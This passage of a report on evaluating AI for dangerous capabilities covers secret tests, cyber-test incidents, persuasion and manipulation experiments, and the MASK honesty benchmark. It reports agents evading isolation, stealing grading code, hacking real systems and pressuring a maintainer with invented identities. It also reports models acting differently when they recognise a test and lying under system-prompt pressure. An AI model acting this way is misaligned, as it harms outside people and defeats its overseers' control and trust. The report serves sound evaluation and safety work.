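Testers can also publish a test's results while keeping some of its contents private. One of ABC-Bench's three tasks tests whether a model can get a DNA order past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. Liu and colleagues describe the task in general terms and report the scores, but they have not published the prompt. Withholding it denies attackers a ready-made request. It also improves the measurement, because it helps keep the prompt out of future models' training data.

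The drawback is that outsiders can't judge whether the prompt was clear, or whether its wording suited some models better than others. Liu and colleagues wrote the prompt to hide the task's purpose, so the wording evidently mattered, but several models recognised the purpose anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%, so the benchmark has no usable score for these models on the task most directly connected with misuse. The refusals are a good sign for the models' safeguards, but they don't show what the models could do without them. A developer can get the missing scores by testing a version without safeguards, but must then keep that version secure.

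Publishing a test can itself be hazardous because it may draw people's attention to a harmful possibility. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this "attention hazard" but give several reasons for publishing anyway: they withheld the prompt, the tasks concern abilities already documented in public literature, and the benchmark measures models rather than providing new help. AI companies were also using it already to test models before release.

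The point about public literature is convincing for the two routine tasks, but less convincing for the withheld one, because Liu and colleagues say that task has no published protocol. The case for publishing that result depends more on the prompt being withheld and on the value of the warning. DNA suppliers and AI developers can strengthen their defences only if they know that models are getting better at evading them. Liu and colleagues also recommend that developers restrict this ability in all models.

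Withholding details of a test may also protect less as models improve. AISI has studied whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from only part of the published details, because success would make access to these tools harder to control. If agents become good at this, they might be able to use a detailed public description of a test to reconstruct much of what its makers left out.

The most restrictive form of publication is a summary, in which a company reports only that it ran a test and what it concluded. A summary contains almost nothing attackers can use, but often very little that is useful to other readers. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. Only one made its data available, four gave no sample size, and four reported no figures for the result, only that the difference was not statistically significant.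 Most of these omissions can't be justified by the risk of helping attackers. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many people took part, but without that number a reader can't tell whether "no significant difference" means that the model gave no help or that the trial was too small to detect it.

### Restricted and classified testing

Governments can avoid some of these compromises by testing in private with real information about weapons and attackers. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government argued that only governments could carry out evaluations for national security, because this work requires very sensitive knowledge. The institute's later *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists this expertise among the advantages of state-backed evaluators. A tester with classified information can ask a model about the step that holds attackers back,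 while a university team might have to guess which step that is or choose something safer.

The drawback is that almost no outsiders can check the work. The public may learn only that a government tested a model and whether it was satisfied with the results. Governments also have their own interests, such as using capable models for defence and intelligence, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether these had influenced a conclusion.

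Anthropic faced a small version of this problem in its 2024 call for tests. It publicly described the cybersecurity skills it wanted to measure and a suitable test format, but for "other national security risks" it said only that it wanted an early warning system. Citing the sensitivity of the subject, it asked applicants to propose a detailed threat model of how different actors could misuse a model and a way to connect that threat model to measurable results. All the categories used the same application form, so the main difference was how little Anthropic said in public.

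Withholding the threat model was a reasonable precaution, because a good threat model can be more useful to an attacker than a list of test questions. But outsiders need the threat model to judge whether a test measures anything relevant, so the public has the least basis for trusting scores on the most sensitive tests.

Governments can protect the contents of a test without keeping their general methods secret. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation arranged to evaluate companies' models in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the testing standards it would use remained unclear. The centre could presumably explain how it chooses tasks, what baselines it uses and how it reaches conclusions without revealing anything about weapons.

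Government institutes have made some progress on shared methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first best-practice guidance in July. Shared methods would make it easier for two governments to test the same model separately and compare their findings, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3's cyber abilities. Agreement between two governments is better evidence than one government's findings alone, though allies may miss the same problems.

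### How can outsiders check a secret test?

A sceptical outsider would like to see the questions, answers, transcripts and exact version of the model, but in a test of weapons knowledge the testers have to keep most of this confidential. The available remedies let outsiders check parts of the process.

Better reporting is the simplest improvement. STREAM, a set of criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models, covers details such as the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they tried to get the model's best performance, and what baseline they compared that performance with. A company can explain nearly all of this without printing a hazardous question, but Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 left out much of it.

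A complete report can still be wrong, so it also matters who did the testing. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for how independent outside evaluators are, what access they get and how openly they report. It addresses a different weakness than STREAM does, because a company can publish a detailed report on a test it ran itself, and a fully independent evaluator can still publish a vague report.

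Vaccaro and colleagues propose that, before testing begins, researchers record their plans in secure registers kept by national institutes and independent reviewers examine the methods. Authorised auditors could later compare the results with the plan without making the sensitive procedures public. This would make it harder for testers to change what counts as alarming after seeing a result, which Anthropic's admission about high scores suggests they can be tempted to do.

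Cryptographers have tools for checking a score without revealing the test. A tester could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions in advance, and a company could do the same for its model. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal the questions or the model, but changing either would change its fingerprint. Researchers have proposed combining these fingerprints with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its data. The company could then prove that the fingerprinted model got a particular score on the fingerprinted questions.

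Such a proof takes far more computing than the test itself, which is a serious obstacle with large models. It also can't show that the questions were good or that testers made a proper effort to get the model's best performance. For example, it can confirm a score that is meaningless because the test covered the wrong skill.

Even with these methods, a trusted person must still read the dangerous parts and be free to disagree in public. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October 2026 assessment for competitive reasons unrelated to weapons. In a report on weapons, readers would find it even harder to tell whether a company had removed something because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

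### Cyber tests that reached real targets

Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent harm caused by running it. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

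OpenAI also reported that on 19 July five agents had reached its research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). This is a problem for every method that depends on withheld answers, because the systems taking the test obtained the grading code themselves, whereas testers usually expect outsiders to be the ones who might steal an answer key.

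Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real and discounted it. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless, but found no attempt to conceal it.

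The British institute's case differed from both. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models were used to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that the models' developers normally use to block cyberattacks, so that it could measure the models' full ability.

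In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also tried to deceive other people directly and left material that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, singled out the deception of real people as new and troubling because nobody had told the agent to do it.

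The behaviour occurred in 10 of the 122 runs overall, but in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, or about 21%. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The rate might have been lower if the runs had been isolated, because some agents used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI also cautions that it saw few events, under unusual conditions, and that it could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

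AISI found several contributing causes. Mistakes in some prompts had led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Nobody had told them not to use the internet against real people, because that instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models. But the prompt mistakes don't fully explain the misbehavior, since it also occurred in some runs where the agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

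AISI had recently published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run them. That kind of test would not have detected this problem, because in July no agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. The harmful activity went through an internet connection that AISI had provided.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made all three, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its testing.

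AISI already used detailed network controls in its other tests and is extending them to the cyber ranges. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of providing it by default. Restricting access protects outsiders better than any of the other changes, but it also makes the test less realistic, because real attackers can look things up and download tools. A model that fails offline might succeed with a connection. Anthropic went further in October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

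AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block forbidden actions while a test is running. Its general security monitoring had detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised behaviour began, and the team then stopped everything within about an hour. Cyber tests are harder to monitor than most software because the model is supposed to attack. The monitor has to distinguish an attack on the practice network from an attack on someone else's network quickly enough to stop the latter.

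The third change is to the design of the tests. AISI said that evaluators should assume a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and should limit in advance what it could do in that case. AISI is also adding checks that tasks are specified correctly and that a model can solve them in the intended way. These checks should improve the results as well as the safety of the test, because failing an impossible task doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested.

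Clearer instructions would probably not have been enough. In replays of the scenario reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce how often it attacked, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave better or may be better at recognising a test. AISI concluded that test environments have to prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

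The Australian government gave similar advice in November. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns organisations against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, giving it limited permissions and short-lived credentials, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

After the incident, AISI also began studying this behaviour in simulations with invented software projects and people. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. These simulations are proxy tasks too, so the results may not carry over to real situations. But AISI can compare them with a real case, which testers of weapons-related abilities generally can't do. The models in Anthropic's tests had also treated real systems as simulated, so testers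 can't assume that a model will hold back once it is connected to the real world.

Even a contained agent may learn more than testers intend. In April, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Testers therefore need to limit what an agent can learn about them as well as what it can do.

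Better containment can limit the damage from mistakes, though it doesn't prevent all of them. AISI's Zero Energy test had a mistake in its setup, but the models had no internet access, and the known consequence was a less informative result.

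## How can persuasion and manipulation be measured?

Persuasion is harder to score than hacking. Testers can check whether a model broke into a practice network, but persuasion happens in another person's mind, and that person also reads the news, talks to friends and sees advertisements. Anthropic named two difficulties in its 2024 call: the lack of a theory of how persuasive models raise real-world risk, and the need to isolate the model's own contribution.

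Isolating the model's contribution depends largely on choosing the right comparison. Suppose a bakery's customers talk to a model for ten minutes, and 30% of them then decide to give up white bread. Some might have done so anyway, or after reading a leaflet or talking to a good salesman. Comparing them with customers who chatted about the weather measures the whole effect of the conversation. Comparing them with leaflet readers measures what the conversation adds to written arguments, and comparing them with the salesman's customers shows whether the model is more persuasive than he is. Researchers have used all three kinds of comparison, so their results are not interchangeable.

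### Where does persuasion become manipulation?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), uses "persuasion" for any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its aim, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion, which removes options by force, is a separate category.

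In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) illustrates the difference between persuasion and manipulation with two models. One gives a patient facts that lead to a good healthcare decision, and the other uses fear to push the patient into a bad one. This pair is easier to judge than other cases because both the method and the result differ.

An argument can be true but one-sided. For example, a model might tell a customer that a bakery's bread has no additives and keeps for five days, without mentioning that it costs three times as much as other bread. David Rand, a senior author of two of the experiments described below, warned in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". But omission alone can't make an argument manipulative, or every election leaflet would count.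 Readers know that a leaflet gives one side and can allow for it. A customer can do the same if the model says it works for the bakery. If the model poses as an impartial nutrition adviser, the customer has no reason to look for what is missing, and the argument fails the requirement of openness.

Under DeepMind's rules, an accurate warning isn't manipulative just because it is frightening. Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear as manipulative only if it exaggerates a real danger or invents one, so a model can tell a heavy smoker that the habit may kill him. A tester therefore can't identify manipulation from tone alone and has to check the facts.

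The definition doesn't make clear whether overwhelming someone with facts counts as manipulation. A model might make nearly 40 checkable claims in 15 minutes, most of them true. None exploits a bias, but few people could evaluate that many in the time. This case matters because the most effective models in recent experiments argued in much this way.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and it occurs even if the manipulation fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation works and the new belief or action is bad for the person. For example, exaggerating a danger to frighten a patient into taking a medicine he needs causes process harm but no outcome harm.

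Researchers measure process harm by propensity, which here means how often the model uses manipulative tactics. For outcome harm, they use efficacy, which is how much the model changes what people believe or do. Efficacy is an imperfect proxy because people can also change their minds for good reasons and to their own benefit.

### What can testers learn without people?

A benchmark can measure a model's propensity to manipulate by putting it in situations where manipulation would be useful and counting how often it manipulates. But the benchmark can't show whether the manipulation would work, because that depends on how a person responds. For example, a guilt-inducing message might persuade one reader and annoy another.

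Some testers try to fill this gap with simulated users, which are other models playing the part of a person. Because these conversations are cheap, testers can run far more of them than they could with volunteers. Testers can also let the model behave more aggressively than would be acceptable with real people. DeepMind gave its simulated users high or low expertise and high or low resistance to the model's suggestions. Varying these traits helps show how the model's tactics change with its audience, but it makes the simulation nearly worthless as a test of whether those tactics work. If testers instruct a simulated user to accept advice, its acceptance is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

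DeepMind ran conversations with both simulated and real users. A model instructed to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users and 30.3% of its replies to real people. With milder instructions, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The simulation therefore ranked the two kinds of instruction correctly and got the ratio between them roughly right, but its rates were more than twice as high as those with real people.

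### Google DeepMind's nine studies

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published a study of nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments had 10,101 participants in total and covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards, and the rest talked to the model for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In half of the conversations, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they suggested no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Everyone then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it.

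- In the policy experiments, participants discussed issues such as police use of live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safer fund and a riskier one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small real bonus.
- In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer drawbacks. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

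Because the control group's cards were also one-sided, comparing against that group measures only how much the conversation adds to reading selective arguments, which is less than the model's whole effect.

The table shows the share of participants who changed their view or acted in the direction the researchers had chosen. "Strengthened" means that people who were neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. "Flipped" means that people who had leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

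| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, told to manipulate against cards (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
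| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

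Odds ratios can make an effect look larger than it is. In finance, 316 people strengthened their view after talking to the manipulative model and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. For the cards, the numbers were 99 and 489, or odds of 0.20. The odds ratio is therefore 4.76, but the share of people who strengthened their view was only about three times as high with the model as with the cards.

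DeepMind reported that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends heavily on the cards it was compared with. The manipulative model strengthened the views of 59% of eligible people in health and 49% in finance. Health still comes last on this measure because the health cards worked almost as well as the model, while the finance cards hardly worked. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards may explain part of the pattern. They had presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. The ranking is more reliable for flipped views, where finance was also ahead in absolute terms.

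The model changed beliefs more reliably than actions. When instructed to manipulate, it clearly outperformed the cards on five of six belief measures but only two of six action measures. One of those two was signing a petition. The petition always matched the participant's final view, and a signature counted only if the petition supported the model's side, so more people may have signed simply because more now agreed with the model.

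Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons, so British and American results may not apply everywhere. For example, participants in India were more willing to act in the health and policy experiments, though they strengthened their views less often. But this doesn't show that Indians are easier or harder for a model to manipulate, because the comparisons cover how often people in each country changed their views or acted, not how much more often they did so with the model than with the cards.

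### Does more manipulation work better?

To measure propensity, DeepMind had another model search the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging an out-group, casting doubt on the person's information sources, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Replies with at least one tactic were more than three times as common when the tested model had instructions to manipulate.

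The extra manipulation made no significant difference to any of the four policy outcomes. The largest gap between the two versions of the model was about three percentage points, for flipped views. With roughly 500 people in each group, the manipulative version could still have an advantage of up to about ten points. In finance and health, the manipulative version did significantly better on three of the eight outcomes. Manipulative instructions can therefore help, but the number of manipulative tactics a model uses doesn't reliably predict how many people it will persuade.

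People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on their sources. No individual tactic was significantly associated with whether people acted. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt mainly when people are already resisting it, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped persuade them.

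The counts are also uncertain. The model that searched for tactics was 95% accurate on clear examples, but on difficult ones it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Experts agreed with the model more than with those raters, but their agreement with it was still slight. If people can't agree on what counts as an appeal to guilt, researchers will struggle to find out whether such appeals work.

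### How persuasive are models?

Most experiments measure persuasion in general, without separating out manipulation. Anthropic's April 2024 study was an early example. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that each generation of models was more persuasive than the last. The models in Anthropic's study are now long out of date, and later experiments are much larger.

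Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They then compared participants' opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so tests that use only written messages probably underestimate how persuasive current models are.

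The researchers also varied the model's strategy. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective. The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Larger models were more persuasive, but how they were trained mattered more. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. The researchers also used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to choose the most persuasive of a small open-weight model's possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly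 the level of the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore have a persuasive model without access to the largest ones.

Effects on votes for well-known politicians seem to be smaller. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the American experiment had 2,306 participants, and the researchers told the model to be respectful and rely on facts. The model had more effect on people who initially opposed its candidate. Rand told Scientific American that it moved people by "a couple of percentage points", which he called substantially more than a typical campaign advertisement. A likely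 reason for the smaller effect is that most Americans had already heard a great deal about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, whereas many of the British participants may never have thought much about their assigned issue.

Political questions have no agreed correct answer, so a change of opinion may be good or bad for the person. Liu, Salvi and colleagues avoided this problem by paying 888 people to answer ten two-choice quiz questions correctly. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human paid to persuade them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

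When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a human did. But people who worked alone were also wrong about 30% of the time, so Claude did not cause most of those wrong answers. Comparing accuracy with and without a persuader isolates Claude's effect better. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. That fell to 55.1% when Claude misled them and to 62.4% when a human did. When the persuaders were truthful, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. The losses from misleading advice directly measure outcome harm, though the harm was very mild because people lost only part of a small quiz payment.

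### Are models more persuasive than experts?

Paid volunteers are a weak standard of comparison, since a political campaign could hire more skilled people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviewed seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that models could match human persuaders, depending on how people used them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set a much harder test by comparing models with expert humans.

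The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The figures below show how far each group moved opinion on British policy issues, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

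| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coached debaters lost to the AI even though they had practised against it and had seen what it would have said in their place. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply, rather than from a special understanding of people. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, so a campaign that let its staff send prepared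 answers might narrow the gap.

The AI also raised more money than canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. After a conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Changing someone's mind and getting them to act may require different methods. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people to consider signing real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. People had to visit another website and enter their name and email address to count as signing, which is better evidence of action than a promise in a survey.

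The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, though with only 15 and eight conditions, a moderate relationship can't be ruled out. The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The model changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and gained signatures mainly among people who already did. A test that measures only opinions would miss much of the effect on signatures.

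### Does personalisation make models more persuasive?

Studies conflict on whether tailored messages persuade people better than generic ones, which matters because many people worry that a model could use personal data to find the argument that works best on each individual. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found an advantage for political advertisements that matched the reader's personality. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference between tailored and generic messages from GPT-4. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby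 and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without that information. This widely cited result is weaker evidence for personalisation than it first appears, because the comparison changes both the persuader and the information. Measuring the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

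The largest test made that comparison. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told models some participants' initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and in some cases their age, politics and other details. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the average effect. Differences in sample size may partly explain why studies conflict. By rough scaling, a similar experiment with 900 people would have a margin of error of about two points either way. It would usually miss an effect this small, and would probably overestimate any significant effect it found.

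Personalisation also differs between the studies: it can mean matching a message to someone's personality or telling the model which party they support. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that someone had confided in for months, which might know about their debts, illnesses and quarrels. The small effect in the largest study is good evidence about a model that has only a short profile of a stranger, but much weaker evidence about one that knows this much about a person.

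### What the experiments leave out

Most of the persuasive effect fades over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and the *Peer Review File* for Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' study gives about a third. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This decay matters much more for lasting changes in public opinion than for an election a week away.

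Repeated contact could offset the decay, but nobody has yet shown whether a model that talks to the same person every week would gain or lose influence. The quiz experiment weakly suggests that it would lose influence. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline occurred when it argued for wrong answers, and people followed it less after they had confidently rejected one. However, people can sometimes tell that advice in a quiz is wrong, while someone who gets misleading advice about a pension may not find out for twenty years.

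The experiments also give the model unusually favorable conditions for persuasion. Participants are paid for their attention, often for ten minutes or more, and no one presents the opposing case. Nature Asia (2025) notes another difference from ordinary life: participants in the election experiments knew the model would try to persuade them. In a real campaign, both sides might use equally good models, and their effects might largely cancel out. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested models arguing for each side of each election, but each participant talked to a model on only one side.

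These gaps make it hard to answer Anthropic's question about real-world risk. If a campaign gets 2% of voters to talk to its model and each moves by 12.9 points, the average opinion among all voters moves by about a quarter of a point. If nothing renews the effect, about 0.04 points remain ten months later. The size of the audience matters as much as the model's skill, but a persuasion experiment measures only the skill. A model could still do serious harm without changing average opinion, for example by persuading a few people to hand over their savings.

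Researchers can't ethically test that kind of harm directly. DeepMind's participants risked a few dollars at most on invented funds, charities and supplements, and the researchers told them the truth afterwards. Other teams test whether a model can persuade people to do something harmless or useful, such as give to charity or abandon a conspiracy theory. As with harmless stand-ins for weapons work, results on these proxy tasks may not carry over to the real harm. People may resist more when they have more to lose, or they may be more afraid and so easier to manipulate. The quiz result is mildly worrying here, because Claude's bad advice lowered accuracy at least as much as its good advice raised it.

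King writes that DeepMind is exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes situations, including conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. King says it also plans to study audio, video and models that can take actions. But an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers try to manipulate people who are grieving, seriously ill or in debt, so experiments will probably provide the least evidence about some of the people most at risk.

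## How can a model's deception of people be tested?

Deception, a form of manipulation, means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. A tester can usually check whether a model's statement is false, but a false statement isn't always deceptive.

Suppose a customer with an allergy asks a bakery's chatbot whether the rye loaf contains walnuts. The chatbot says no, but the loaf is full of them. At least four explanations are possible:

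- The bakery changed the recipe last week and the model only knows the old one. This is an error.
- The model had no information about the loaf and made up a plausible answer. Researchers call this hallucination.
- The customer had asked the chatbot to play a crooked baker in a comedy sketch. This is role-play, and the customer isn't misled.
- The bakery had told the model to sell more rye bread, and the model knew about the walnuts but hid them. This is deception.

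To tell these apart, the tester has to ask the model about the loaf when it has no reason to mislead anyone. If the answer then mentions the walnuts, the model already had the right information. The tester also has to find out why the answer changed, for example by removing the sales instruction and keeping everything else the same.

### MASK

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the first of these comparisons with 1,500 items, 1,000 of them public. Each item concerns a fact that testers can check, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Testers first send the model a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, perhaps in a press statement it is asked to draft. They then ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two related questions.

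If the neutral answers agree, testers treat them as the model's belief, B. Another model extracts the claim, S, from the reply given under pressure. The model has lied if S differs from B, and its honesty score is 1 − P(lie). A model that states a false belief is therefore inaccurate but honest. In about 27% of the items, the prompt supplies the facts, so testers skip the neutral questions and assume that B matches those facts.

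In early 2025, lying rates among ten well-known models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. No model openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. The honesty score is the share of cases in which a model doesn't lie, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, and at least 27 points of that came from cases where it evaded the question or had no stable belief. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the leaderboard for the private items, reports such cases at a rate of 25–35% for most models.

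The paper's best-known finding is that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Some of this apparent dishonesty may come from the scoring. MASK can't count a model as lying if it has no consistent belief, and larger models answer neutral questions consistently more often, so they have more beliefs to contradict. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* later added seven newer models. Most fitted the old trend, but two were much more honest than expected from it and also ranked near the top for accuracy.

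Some scores are now much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Grading errors matter more when scores are this high. In a check of 150 examples from the original study, the automatic grader agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. That level of agreement is enough to distinguish a lying rate of 27% from one of 63%, but a similar error rate could account for much of a reported lying rate of 5%.

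Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, had a lower honesty rate than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to follow system prompts that called for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its written reasoning described the claims as false but the text as "low-harm".

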